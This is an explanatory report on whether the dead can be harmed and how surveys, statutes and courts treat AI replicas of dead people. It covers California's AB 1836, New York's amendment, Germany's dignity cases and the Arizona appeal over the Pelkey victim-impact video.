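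Other experiments bear on unfelt harm, the starting point of the main argument for posthumous harm. In *Happiness and well-being*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) tested reactions to a man much like the one in Nagel's example, who is cheerful and satisfied only because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. People judged how well he was doing mostly by his state of mind, although his actual situation affected ratings of whether he had a "good life" more than ratings of whether he was "happy". When the researchers paired good and bad feelings with good and bad circumstances, the circumstances had a sizeable effect, but a much smaller one than the feelings. So people seem to accept that something can be bad for a person without being felt, but they give it less weight than Nagel's example might suggest.

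Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, added desires to the comparison. Participants read about a painter called Richard and answered the question "How well did Richard's life go for him?" on a seven-point scale. The versions varied how happy he was, whether he had wanted to be a painter, and how successful he became. All three affected the answers, happiness especially strongly. The words "for him" make this a better question than asking how good a life is, which could mean how admirable it is. Anyone who thinks getting what Richard wanted matters apart from how it felt accepts part of the desire theorist's case. But they could still agree with Overvold that wishes about what happens after death don't count, because the versions differ only in what happens while Richard is alive.

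### Do people think the dead have minds?

Many survey respondents believe in an afterlife, so they may not be answering the philosophers' question about posthumous harm. *Sociodemographic variations of belief in life after death across 22 Countries* reports that belief is highest among people who attend religious services at least weekly and lowest among those who never do. Even in the sample of science-oriented Finns in *A Sense of Continuity in Mortality?*, 14% wrote of a religious or spiritual afterlife.

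Doyle and Gray (2020), in *How people perceive the minds of the dead*, measured how much mind people see in someone who has died. Participants rated ten statements, such as that the person still has emotions or can remember his life, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). As Doyle and Gray expected, participants in one experiment saw more mind in a man who was conscious when he died (average rating 4.20) than in a man who died in a coma (3.47).

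Each statement began with "In some way", so a participant could have agreed that a man "lives on" while thinking only of his children's memories. Doyle and Gray therefore ran a stricter version that dropped the phrase and stressed that the man was dead. Each of the 336 participants read about only one man. The averages fell to 2.64 for the conscious man and 2.17 for the man in a coma, both well below the midpoint of 4. The difference between the two men remained, but the average participant denied that either still had a mind. German participants in *The living dead?*, which compared attitudes to the dead and to unresponsive patients, also tended to disagree with every statement that attributed mental abilities to a dead person.

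People may find it easier to imagine some mental states continuing after death than others. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* describes a study in which more than 10,000 people in 24 countries read about a grandmother who had died and judged whether she could still be hungry or still love someone. The researchers wanted to know whether people everywhere separate the mind from the body, and they report evidence that people judge states like hunger differently from states like love. But someone can find continuing love more plausible than continuing hunger and still believe in neither.

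The same separation may affect how people think about replicas. According to *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, people asked what would survive the body's death tend to choose psychological traits, especially those involving knowledge and belief. When they consider a replica of someone's body, they tend to see those traits as the least likely to carry over. These experiments weren't about chatbots. If the intuition extends to chatbots, people might accept that a replica had the grandmother's voice but doubt that it had her opinions, which are what her grandson would want to consult.

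### Wronging and harming a dead restaurant owner

Doyle and Gray also asked 112 people about a man who wanted his eldest son to inherit his traditional restaurant and keep it as it was. After the man died, the son modernized the menu. Participants rated six statements about whether this was wrong or immoral and whether it victimized the father, harmed him or caused him suffering. The average rating on the same seven-point scale was 2.87 if the father had died conscious and 2.53 if he had died in a coma, so participants mostly disagreed with the statements. That may reflect the choice of example. We have less reason to honor a father's wish about how his son should run a restaurant than his wish about his own body, and many people would let the son change the menu while the father was alive.

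Participants who saw more mind in the father didn't judge the son more harshly for that reason. This fits the idea that we can wrong people who no longer have minds, but it doesn't confirm Levenbook's claim, because the researchers averaged responses to all six statements into one score. If people thought the son had acted badly but denied he had harmed his father, the average wouldn't show it.

Comparing the answers about wrongdoing with those about harm would be a start. In a better experiment, participants would read about Zed's family burying him against his wishes, and each would answer one randomly assigned question: whether the family wronged him, harmed him or made his life go worse. Researchers would also ask participants what they think happens after death, and include a version in which someone secretly disregards a living man's wishes.

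Even a lopsided survey result wouldn't settle whether the dead have interests. Bronsteen and colleagues say no good philosopher would simply defer to survey answers about well-being, though most philosophers count ordinary intuitions as evidence. How much weight these intuitions deserve depends partly on where they come from. For example, the intuition that Alex's life went worse carries less weight if the same process leads people to think he was less happy.

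### Consent to a digital replica

People's views on whether someone may build a replica of a dead person depend heavily on what that person wanted. In a study from August 2023, 222 American adults read a story about Catherine, who dies in a car accident in her twenties. Her grieving friends are thinking of paying a company to recreate her as a "virtual android" from her messages, recordings and pictures, but they don't know what she would have thought of it.

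Participants first judged the plan without knowing Catherine's wishes, then supposed that her parents had agreed to it. Finally, a random half learned that Catherine herself had agreed to a replica, and the rest learned that she had objected.

| What participants knew | Acceptable | Neutral | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catherine's wishes unknown | 11% | 12% | 77% |
| Her parents agreed | 27% | 16% | 57% |
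| Catherine had agreed | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| Catherine had objected | 3% | 8% | 89% |

Catherine's objection made a fairly small difference, because most people rejected the plan even when they knew nothing about her wishes. Her consent counted for far more than her parents' did, but a quarter of those who knew she had consented still found the replica unacceptable.

These figures might differ for another story. The questions reminded participants of "major concerns such as ethics and privacy", which probably encouraged disapproval, and friends rather than relatives wanted the replica. The results also don't show why Catherine's wishes mattered. Some participants may have thought that a replica would be bad for her. Others may have wanted their own wishes to be respected one day, which is Partridge's reason for honouring wills.

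When participants imagined themselves in Catherine's place, 28% said they would agree to a replica and 59% said they would not. When they imagined being her parents, only 17% would agree. TechRadar reports a commercial poll of 3,000 people by EduBrain, in which one in three millennials and one in four members of Generation Z wanted to preserve themselves using AI, compared with 10% of Generation X. "Preserving" oneself sounds more attractive than having friends buy an android, so the two polls aren't directly comparable. In the EduBrain poll, 27% of Generation Z respondents also wanted to immortalize their relatives. If those relatives feel as most of Generation X does, letting the next of kin decide would produce replicas of people who didn't want to be replicated.

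Relatives may also misjudge what a dead person would have wanted. In one study, people rated three strangers from photographs and learned a week later that one of them had died. They then rated him more favourably than before, especially on traits such as kindness, while their ratings of the other two didn't change. A grieving family has much stronger reasons to remember someone as generous and agreeable, and so perhaps as someone who wouldn't have objected.

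The purpose of a replica also matters. Arbel and Lopez (2025) surveyed Americans nationwide for *Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave* and found broad support for family-controlled memorials and educational uses, but overwhelming opposition to commercial and political uses, even by relatives. They propose that courts presume families may make memorial and educational replicas, unless there is evidence against it, and require explicit consent for commercial and political ones. Catherine's case suggests a stricter rule, since most people rejected a private replica meant to comfort the bereaved. The difference may come from who wanted the replica or from the use of an android, and an experiment could vary these separately.

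Laskor, Owen and Charlesworth interviewed 69 stakeholders for *Multi-stakeholder perspectives on governing innovation in the digital afterlife* and found a widespread view that somebody should govern such replicas. But stakeholders are likely to have thought about the subject much more than the general public.

### Wishes that people don't record

It is easy to tell a pollster what should happen to your messages after you die, but acting on that wish takes time and means thinking about death. *Two in Three Japanese Adults Want “Digital Estate” Deleted After Death* reports a survey by the market research company Rakuten Insight of adults aged 20 to 60. Although two in three wanted deletion, only 4.0% of respondents had begun any kind of end-of-life planning, 7.0% said they would begin soon, and 58.6% said they would when the time came. Waiting is reasonable for most people of that age, though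 some die young, as Catherine did in her twenties.

Companies have encountered a similar gap. Eternime offered people a way to build digital versions of themselves to leave behind, but couldn't attract many users. Morse and Birnhack argue that the "privacy paradox", in which people say they value privacy but do little to protect it, persists in a changed form in the data they leave after death.

A will, or an account setting that names someone to manage a person's data, is better evidence of her wishes than a poll answer, because she took some trouble over it. If she left neither, we can infer very little, since she might have been happy with the default, unaware of the setting, or unwilling to think about dying. An AI company that treated missing instructions as permission would often be wrong if the Japanese respondents meant what they said.

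### Choosing a default

Since most people won't leave instructions, the default matters a great deal. An opt-in rule allows a replica only if the person agreed to it, while an opt-out rule allows one unless the person objected. A simple economic model compares them. Suppose that recording a wish either way costs a person e, in effort or discomfort, and that a replica of anyone gives their family a net benefit f. People record a wish only if they care enough to make it worth the cost. The advantage of opt-in over opt-out, per person, is then:

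A = e(R − C) − S(m + f)

R is the share of people who would bother to refuse under opt-out, C is the share who would bother to consent under opt-in, and S is the share who would stay silent under both. m is the average net benefit that these silent people get from their own replicas, and it is negative if replicas are bad for them. The first part of the formula is the trouble that opt-in saves when more people object than agree. The second part is what society gains or loses from replicas of the silent people, which only opt-out allows.

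If everyone in Catherine's survey acted on their answer, R would be 0.59, C would be 0.28 and S would be about 0.14. With those shares, if the silent were indifferent (m = 0), opt-in would be better unless f was more than about twice e. If instead only one person in ten with a preference recorded it, R − C would shrink to about 0.03 and S would rise to 0.91. Whether opt-in was better would then depend almost entirely on whether the silent lose more from unwanted replicas than their families gain.

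No survey can give that figure, because it depends on what counts as a loss. A hedonist would include in m only feelings, such as worry about becoming a chatbot, while a desire theorist could also include unwanted replicas of people who never worried about it. Two designers could therefore accept all the survey results and still choose different defaults. The model also depends on the default not changing what people want, and research on organ donation suggests that it may.

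Opt-in can be a fair arrangement among the living, whether or not the dead have interests. The people who would live under the rule will all die, and if most of them don't want replicas of themselves, they can reasonably choose a default that suits the majority and lets the minority consent. Surveys are good evidence for this argument, but they should sample the people the rule will cover. Only American adults judged Catherine's case, so their answers can't show which default people elsewhere would choose. The argument is also weaker for people who died before anyone could ask them. The grandmother wrote that nobody should publish her diary, but she had no reason to say whether a machine might imitate her.

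## Law: what statutes and courts protect after death

An opt-in rule for replicas is useful only if somebody can enforce it after the person dies. Legislatures and courts have long dealt with this problem, because people also leave wishes about their bodies, money, papers and reputations. A law that carries out such a wish may protect the dead person, the heirs or the public, and its wording often doesn't make clear which. Two useful clues are who can waive the protection and what happens to it when the dead person has no surviving relatives. If the heirs can sell the protection, and it disappears when there are no heirs, it probably exists for their benefit.

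### Wills and their limits

A will lets people decide who gets their property, and an executor has to follow it even if the family wants something else. But only living people can take a disobedient executor to court, and they usually do so because they stand to receive something. A wish that would benefit nobody alive is therefore much less secure.

A Victorian case closely resembles Zed's. Henry Crookenden, who died in 1875, left instructions for his friend Eliza Williams to burn his body, but his family buried him. Williams got permission to move the coffin to Wales, took it to Milan instead, had him cremated there and sued his executors for her expenses. The judge in *Williams v Williams* (1882) ruled against her, holding that nobody can own a corpse, so nobody can dispose of one by will. Funeral wishes still don't bind executors in England, although many American states let people leave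 binding written directions.

Courts also stop the dead from destroying property. Louise Johnston of St. Louis directed her executor to demolish her house and sell the land, which would have reduced about $40,000 of property to about $650. Her neighbours sued, and in *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust* (1975) a Missouri court forbade the demolition. Johnston could have demolished the house while she was alive, but the court reasoned that living owners bear the cost of such waste, which restrains most of them. It also found that the demolition would not benefit even Johnston, since neither her will nor the evidence suggested any reason for it. A desire theorist might answer that it would benefit her because she wanted it.

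Courts use the rule against perpetuities to limit how long the dead can control property. Traditionally, a gift is valid only if it is certain from the start that the recipient's claim will either become secure or fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the gift takes effect. Suppose a woman leaves her farm to the first of her descendants to become a doctor. That might not happen for two centuries, so the gift is void, even if a granddaughter is already at medical school. A gift to the first of her children to become a doctor is valid, because it must succeed or fail within her children's lifetimes. The rule lets people provide for those they know and keeps land available to later generations. England has since replaced the traditional period with 125 years, and some American states have abolished the rule.

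Charitable trusts can last for ever, so courts need a way to change them. If a gift's purpose has become impossible, illegal or impractical, a doctrine called cy-près allows courts to redirect the gift to a similar purpose, provided the donor had a general charitable intention. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left money for books, newspapers and lectures that would turn the public against slavery. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery before his trustees had settled their disputes over the will. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), the Massachusetts court redirected the money to help people freed from slavery.

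Senator Augustus Bacon left land to the city of Macon, Georgia, as a park for white people only. When the Constitution no longer allowed the city to run it that way, the Georgia courts decided that segregation mattered so much to Bacon that he would rather have had no park. They gave the land to his heirs, and the Supreme Court let the decision stand in *Evans v. Abney* (1970). The judges had to infer what Bacon would have wanted in circumstances he hadn't planned for. They may well have been right, but everyone in Macon lost the park as a result.

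### Reputation, secrets and data

*A Right to Be Left Dead*, an article in the California Law Review, finds that in the United States dignity claims mostly end at death, consumer protections continue, and property claims fall in between. Usually, nobody can sue over the defamation of a dead person. One court explained that after death "there is no extant reputation to injure". Another common explanation is that the dead can't take offence.

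Neither explanation is convincing. People have reputations after death, and defamation law protects a living person's reputation even when that person is unaware of the damage. A better reason is that historians need to be able to revise what we think of the dead without having to defeat the families of the dead in court. Rhode Island makes a narrow exception for defamatory obituaries published within three months of the death.

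Courts can protect a dead person's secrets without deciding whether he still has interests, as two Supreme Court cases about Vincent Foster show. Foster, a White House lawyer, consulted an attorney nine days before he killed himself in 1993. In *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* (1998), the Court kept the attorney's notes from prosecutors because clients would speak less frankly to their lawyers if confidentiality ended when the client died. Partridge defends honouring wills on similar grounds. In *National Archives v. Favish* (2004), the Court refused to release photographs of Foster's body because his relatives had a privacy interest of their own.

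The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to the personal data of the dead, but it lets member states make their own rules. A Danish statute protects personal data for ten years after death. Spain lets relatives and heirs ask a company to let them see a dead person's data, or to correct or delete it, unless the person expressly prohibited this. China gives close relatives similar powers for the sake of *their own* legitimate interests, unless the dead person arranged otherwise.

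A family's interests may conflict with a dead person's privacy. In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice let the parents of a fifteen-year-old girl read her Facebook messages. She had died under a train in Berlin, and they wanted to find out whether she had killed herself. The court held that her parents had inherited her contract with Facebook, much as they would have inherited her letters. It based its decision on inheritance, not on evidence that she would have agreed.

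### The right of publicity after death

The right of publicity is the right to control the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. American states that extend it beyond death generally treat it as property, so the owner can leave it in a will and the new owner can sell it. MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* (2026) reports that it lasts 10 to 100 years after death in the states that recognize it.

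The right to control commercial use of a dead person's name and likeness can end up with someone that person never chose. When Marilyn Monroe died in 1962, California did not recognize this right after death. Her will left most of what remained of her estate after specific gifts to her acting teacher, Lee Strasberg. In 2007, California's legislature decided to treat people who died before 1985 as if they had owned the right at death and passed it on through their wills. This would have benefited Strasberg's widow, whom he married after Monroe's death. But her company lost its claim to the right because the estate had long maintained that Monroe was legally a New Yorker, and New York did not then recognize the right after death.

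The legislature was deciding who should receive the income from this right. It can't have been carrying out Monroe's wishes about the right, because she couldn't have known that it would exist.

### California and New York

California and New York have adapted this property right to digital replicas. California's statute, AB 1836, took effect on January 1, 2025, and New York's amendment followed on December 11. The table is based on AGORA's *California AB 1836* (2024), which reproduces the statute, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025). The duration of New York's right comes from Ochoa's *New York's New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*.

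| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Anyone whose name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness had commercial value at death, or because of the death | People domiciled in New York at death who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living |
| Uses of a replica | Expressive audiovisual works and sound recordings | Audiovisual works, sound recordings and live musical performances, if the user knows it is an unauthorized replica |
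| Duration | 70 years after death | 40 years after death, for people who died on or after May 29, 2021 |
| Who can consent | Whoever received the right by contract, trust or will; otherwise the spouse, children, grandchildren or parents | Whoever received the right by contract, trust or will; otherwise the relatives listed in the statute |
| Damages | $10,000 or the actual loss, whichever is greater | $2,000 or the actual loss, whichever is greater, plus profits and possibly punitive damages |
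| Main exceptions | News, comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody; documentary or biographical uses that don't pass as authentic recordings; fleeting uses | Parody, satire, commentary and criticism; newsworthy, documentary or biographical works; performers portrayed as themselves, except in live music; incidental uses |

Neither state would protect the grandmother who left a diary. Her likeness had no commercial value when she died, and later fame would bring her within California's definition only if it came from her death. Both states also define a replica as an imitation of a voice or visual appearance, so a chatbot that only copied her prose wouldn't be a replica.

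New York's rule used to cover replicas only in scripted works where the dead performer appeared as a fictional character, or in live musical performances, and only if the public was likely to think that the rights holder had approved. A producer could avoid liability by putting a clear disclaimer in the credits. The amendment deleted the words about deception and particular kinds of work, although Bigman, in *Publicity Rights Are Expanding in the Shadow of the First Amendment*, describes it as removing a requirement of commercial use. MSK's *New York State Legislature's Preliminary Response to AI* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that a plaintiff no longer needs to show that the public was likely to be misled. A film can now break the law even if it discloses that it uses an unauthorized replica.

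California's older rule covers only merchandise and advertising. Its new rule for replicas has no such limit, as the New York State Bar Association points out. A musician who released a song with a dead rapper's cloned voice could therefore be liable even if he wasn't using the voice to sell a product.

Both statutes mostly serve the people who own the rights. If a Californian left no instructions and didn't transfer the rights, the relatives who together hold more than half of them decide, "for the benefit of all of those persons", meaning the relatives. The statute doesn't require them to follow the dead person's wishes. In both states, the rights end if the person didn't transfer them and none of the listed relatives survives. California's list omits siblings. A studio could therefore replicate a singer who died in California without a will, spouse, children or living parents, even if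 she had repeatedly told interviewers she would hate it.

California also denies damages for any use before the new owner registers a claim with the state. New York requires registration for claims over a dead person's name or likeness, but not for a performer's digital replica, according to LexBlog. In California, a record company with an exclusive contract for a musician's services or recordings can also sue. These details make more sense as ways to manage an asset than as ways to protect the dead, because a replica made before registration would violate a dead singer's wishes just as much as one made afterwards.

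A property right can still serve the person while she is alive. She can sell it, restrict it in a will, or enjoy knowing that it will support her children. The office of AB 1836's sponsor, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan (2024), said that individuals and their estates deserve to control their likeness "and profit from it". The performers' union, SAG-AFTRA, also supported both bills. Its letter to New York's governor said that the amendment would update the law for emerging technologies (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). The union's members have their own reason to support such laws, because a studio may have to hire them if it can't cheaply use a digital replica of a dead actor.

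### Other states and Congress

Since July 2024, Tennessee's ELVIS Act has treated everyone's voice, including a simulation of it, as property. Afterlife AI's *ELVIS Act Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells digital personas, explains that the right lasts ten years after death and then continues until the estate goes two straight years without using it commercially. Heirs who believe a singer wanted to be left alone may therefore have to keep selling something with her name or voice on it, or lose the power to stop other people from doing so.

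Washington's law, in force since June 10, 2026, covers every person, living or dead, famous or not, wherever they lived, according to IP & Media Law Updates' *Washington State Enacts Broad Deepfake Personality Rights Law*. It also covers noncommercial uses and uses by nonprofits. But it applies only to a "forged digital likeness", which must be indistinguishable from a genuine depiction, misrepresent the person and be likely to deceive a reasonable observer.

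Courts in Washington can award money for emotional distress, humiliation and damage to reputation. When the person is dead, only the relatives can feel the distress. But on the desire-frustration account, damage to reputation could be bad for the person who died. An award for it would then be the closest any of these American statutes comes to compensating the dead, although the money would go to someone else.

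Washington may also have trouble applying its law to people with no connection to the state. In 2014 a federal appeals court let Washington apply its earlier publicity statute to Jimi Hendrix, who was legally a New Yorker when he died, but the court limited its ruling to the facts of that case. IP & Media Law Updates gives the example of a New York filmmaker who reconstructs a dead Floridian for a documentary shown nationally. The filmmaker might be liable in Washington even though neither person had any connection to the state.

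MultiState reports that in 2026 several states considered creating such rights or extending them, in some cases to 100 years. After a century, nearly everyone who knew the person would be dead, and the owner may be a company deciding on behalf of someone none of its staff ever met.

The NO FAKES Act, still a bill in Congress, would create a national right covering everyone's voice and visual likeness. Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by a unanimous voice vote on June 18, 2026. Senator Ted Cruz then blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

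Under the bill, the right would pass to heirs at death and end no more than 70 years later, as IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026) reports. PolicyRisk's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a summary of the House version, describes an initial ten-year term that the owner can renew for five years at a time by showing recent authorized public use. The renewal requirement would release likenesses that nobody is using, which helps film-makers and historians. But like Tennessee's similar rule, it would treat an estate that stays silent out of respect the same as one that has lost interest.

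### Dignity instead of property

German courts base their protection of the dead on the constitution's guarantee of human dignity. Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto* portrayed an actor who prospered under the Nazis and closely resembled Gustaf Gründgens. After Gründgens died in 1963, his adopted son sued to stop publication. In 1971, the Federal Constitutional Court let a ban on the book stand. It held that the state's duty to protect a person's dignity doesn't end at death, although the need for protection fades as memories of the person fade.

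The relatives act more like guardians than owners here. They can ask a court to stop a violation of the dead person's dignity, but they generally can't collect damages for the indignity itself, because the money would not benefit the person who suffered it.

Germany also recognizes a financial interest in a dead person's image. In 1999, Marlene Dietrich's daughter won a case against a producer who had licensed her mother's name and picture for merchandise. The Federal Court of Justice held that heirs inherit the right to use a likeness commercially, but must follow the dead person's express or presumed wishes. A German heir would therefore misuse this right by selling replicas of a mother who had hated the idea. Neither AB 1836 nor New York's amendment imposes a similar duty. In a later case about the actor Klaus Kinski, the German court limited the financial protection to ten years.

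In Spain, people can use a will to name someone to defend their honour, privacy and image after death. If they don't, their spouse, descendants, direct ancestors and siblings who were alive when they died can act. If there are none, the public prosecutor can act for up to eighty years after the death. Someone who died alone, like Zed in the version where a city arranges his funeral, could therefore still have a defender. This suggests that Spanish law isn't only protecting the family, although the public may also have an interest in decent treatment of the dead.

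China's Civil Code lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue over harm to the person's name, portrait, reputation, privacy or remains, and lets other close relatives sue if none of these survive. It also protects the names and reputations of heroes and martyrs where an insult would harm the public interest. This second protection can benefit the state's version of history more than the dead themselves. For example, someone who fought for the revolution and came to regret it would presumably not want prosecutors to punish a historian for mentioning that regret.

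In 2025 Denmark's government proposed amending copyright law to prohibit people from sharing realistic digital imitations of others without consent, with protection lasting until fifty years after death. Unlike California's replica rule, the proposal was not limited to people whose likeness had commercial value.

### A person's wishes and an estate's powers

The actor Robin Williams, who died in August 2014, used a trust to leave the rights to his name, signature, photograph and likeness to a charitable foundation. He barred their exploitation for 25 years, until August 2039. Reporters at the time suggested tax may have been part of the reason. American tax authorities can count the value of a dead celebrity's likeness as part of the estate, and Michael Jackson's executors spent years disputing how much his was worth.

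The restriction binds the foundation because Williams gave it the rights on that condition. It can't prevent satire, commentary or a biographical film that falls within California's exceptions. The restriction ends in 2039, but California's protection runs for 70 years after death, so the foundation could license replicas from then until 2084 unless some other condition prevented it. That may be what Williams intended if he just wanted to spare his family, but if he disliked the idea of performing after death, the trust only delayed the problem.

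His plan would have been risky in Tennessee. If his foundation had refused every commercial use for 25 years, the right would have ended after about twelve years, unless something else, such as the sale of old recordings, counted as use. Anyone could then have made the replicas he had tried to prevent.

Dolly Parton's wishes are harder to interpret. She died in August 2026 and had been exploring an avatar show (The Irish Times, *Dolly Parton was exploring an avatar show*, 2026). Her sister Stella soon complained about "fake AI garbage" (Patton, *Dolly Parton's Sister Says 'Fake AI Garbage' Has Been Challenging to Ignore*, 2026). These facts are compatible, since somebody might want a show she had helped design and hate a stranger's imitation. But exploring a show doesn't mean she had agreed to one, and it is very weak evidence of what she would have thought about an advertisement or a chatbot.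 Tennessee law leaves those decisions to whoever now holds the rights.

A rule that requires the estate's consent doesn't restrain the estate. Families can make replicas, as one in Arizona did for a sentencing hearing. An AI developer who relied on the statutes would ask for proof that the customer owned the rights, then build whatever the customer ordered. To respect the dead person, the developer would also have to ask whether she left instructions, and refuse if they prohibited the replica. That check would protect only people who had written something down.

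### The free-speech objection

Critics object that these laws let heirs control what living people may say about the dead. Suppose a director wants to criticize a dead star's patriotic war films by casting a replica of the star as a deserter. California exempts criticism, and New York exempts commentary, but nobody can be sure how a court would classify the role. A studio might ask the family for permission to be safe, and the family might refuse because the part is unflattering. The public would then never see the film, even if the studio would have won in court.

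Supporters reply that the exceptions protect most speech of any importance. Senator Chris Coons, a sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, says the 2026 version strengthens protection "without compromising Americans' free speech rights" (Office of Senator Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*). But much depends on how the exceptions are worded. Bigman notes that the 2025 version exempted satire and commentary only if they were "consistent with the public interest", which could make judges decide whether a joke served that interest. New York's law used to exempt biographical works "regardless of the degree of fictionalization", but the amended text exempts works "including some degree" of it. A heavily fictionalized drama about a real singer may therefore have lost its protection.

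Another reply is that criticism rarely requires a replica, since the director could hire a living actor to play the star, write an essay or use clips from the original films. That's fair for most criticism of the dead, but courts don't usually require artists to choose the least objectionable medium. In a 2001 case about T-shirts with drawings of the Three Stooges, who were all dead, California's Supreme Court asked whether the artist had added significant creative elements or mainly copied their likenesses, and it ruled against the artist. A replica that plays a new role in a new story might pass that test more easily than a drawing of performers as they were, even though it uses much more of the person.

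Some supporters emphasize deception, because a replica can make the public believe that someone said or did things that never happened. Preventing deception is the strongest reason for Washington's law. IP & Media Law Updates expects a challenge to that law because it extends to non-commercial speech, and raises the question of whether a disclaimer would avoid liability. Preventing deception can't justify the part of New York's law that covers openly labelled replicas. That part has to be justified by something else, such as the heirs' property, the jobs of living actors or the wishes of the dead.

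CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, raised a related objection in a joint letter about AB 1836, arguing that liability should be limited to cases that cause harm and that the law should distinguish developers of AI systems from their users. A harm requirement would allow most replicas of people whose heirs weren't selling anything if harm means financial loss, but it could prohibit a profitable replica that delighted the heirs if harm includes frustrating what the dead person wanted. AB 1836 avoids the question of what counts as harm by awarding at least $10,000 to an injured party who can't prove any loss.

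*A Right to Be Left Dead* agrees that legislatures may restrict replicas but argues that the right should be narrower for the dead than for the living. Death reduces the risk that consumers will mistake a replica for an endorsement and greatly weakens the privacy claim, while the interests of living speakers remain as strong as before. The article criticizes New York and Louisiana for applying much the same rules before and after death. It proposes limiting how long the right lasts and giving special attention to what the person directed in a will and whether she had exploited her likeness while alive. Considering past exploitation would suit performers but exclude the grandmother, who never sold her likeness and may have had better reasons than a film star for wanting privacy.

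The constitutional objection applies only to governments. A company isn't censoring anyone in the legal sense when it refuses to let its model imitate a dead person who had asked not to be imitated, so it can protect the dead more strictly than an American legislature could. It still has to consider the director with the war film, who loses the same scene whether a court forbids it or the company's model refuses to produce it.

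## Deployed replicas: what happened when systems spoke for the dead

Families and companies were making replicas of dead people before most legislatures had rules for them. In the best-documented case, two Arizona courts considered a video in which a dead man appeared to address his killer, using words his sister had written.

### Christopher Pelkey's statement

In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, 37, in a road-rage confrontation at a traffic light in Chandler, Arizona. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which also covers the later appeal, reports that the first jury's guilty verdicts were set aside because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter in March 2025, and the sentencing hearing followed on May 1.

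Arizona lets victims give impact statements in any digital format, as the family's lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, told CBS News. Dozens of relatives expressed their anger in statements, Good Morning America reports. Pelkey's older sister, Stacey Wales, also played a video in which an AI-generated Pelkey spoke to the court. Wales told Gault (2026, *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*) that she wrote the script herself, without AI. Her husband Tim and his business partner Scott Yentzer spent days on the video, according to Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*. "Our goal was to make the judge cry," Wales said in an interview quoted in PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025).

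In her script, the figure first explained that it was a version of Pelkey, recreated through AI from his picture and voice profile. It called the video a true representation of who he was, unlike his portrayal in the courtroom. It told Horcasitas that the two men could have been friends in another life, and that Pelkey believed in forgiveness and in a God who forgives. The video also included real footage of Pelkey.

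The defence had no advance notice of the video. Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, remembers thinking "Is this really happening?", but he didn't object.

Judge Todd Lang said he loved the AI and felt that the forgiveness was genuine. In remarks quoted in WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot*, he told the relatives that they had demanded the maximum sentence but had still allowed Pelkey "to speak from his heart, as you saw it". The last four words suggest he knew that he had heard the relatives' view of Pelkey. But he immediately added, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence," as if Pelkey himself had spoken.

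Lang then imposed a sentence of ten and a half years, the longest available because the state had alleged no aggravating factors. The defence had asked for seven years, and prosecutors for nine (according to Bot Mutiny's account of the appeal opinion) or nine and a half (according to Good Morning America). If Lang took the video as evidence that Pelkey wanted mercy, he did not shorten the sentence because of it.

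Lamm believes the video lengthened the sentence, and he told ABC News that the judge had heard a "kinder, more gentle" Pelkey. The message of forgiveness could have had that effect, because a man who forgives his killer is very sympathetic, and killing a more sympathetic victim may seem worse. If Pelkey would have wanted mercy for Horcasitas, the video may have made it less likely.

### What the appeals court decided

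On September 30, 2026, three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld Horcasitas's conviction but vacated his sentence. He hadn't objected at the hearing, so he had to show fundamental error, a much harder test to meet than if he had objected.

The state argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to Pelkey, her brother, and the video reflected what she believed he would have said. It added that the video was consistent with something Pelkey had written, which his brother read aloud at the hearing. The state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited as Wales's work and no different from other videos shown at sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

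The panel compared the video with photographs from an earlier Arizona case that showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs came close to being unfairly prejudicial, but they recorded a real moment, whereas the video showed Pelkey's thoughts as his sister imagined them. The panel wrote that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes a victim would have said and the victim's own voice and opinions. It saw no problem with the real footage. But the AI figure had described the video as a true representation of Pelkey, and the panel held that no disclaimer could correct that.

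In *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, a lawyer's summary of the decision, Brown (2026) describes this as a problem of attribution. Wales could tell the court what she thought her brother would say, but the video presented her words as his. The panel couldn't tell exactly how much the video had influenced Lang, but it was sure the video had played some role and held that this made the sentencing fundamentally unfair.

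In 2025 Maura Grossman, who studies the use of AI in courts, saw no major legal or ethical issue in the case. She told OPB (*After an Arizona man was shot*, 2025) that the video was shown to a judge rather than a jury, and that nobody had submitted it as evidence. People generally expect judges to be better than jurors at setting aside an emotional appeal, but Lang knew he was watching a replica and was moved by it anyway. Wales thinks a soundbite has misrepresented Lang, because he spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once. Bot Mutiny replies that the remarks quoted in the opinion refer to it several times.

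In early October 2026 the new sentencing still had no firm date. Gault reports that Lang will preside again. He also reports that Wales, who said "Chris's sentiment does not change," is prepared to read her brother's script aloud herself.

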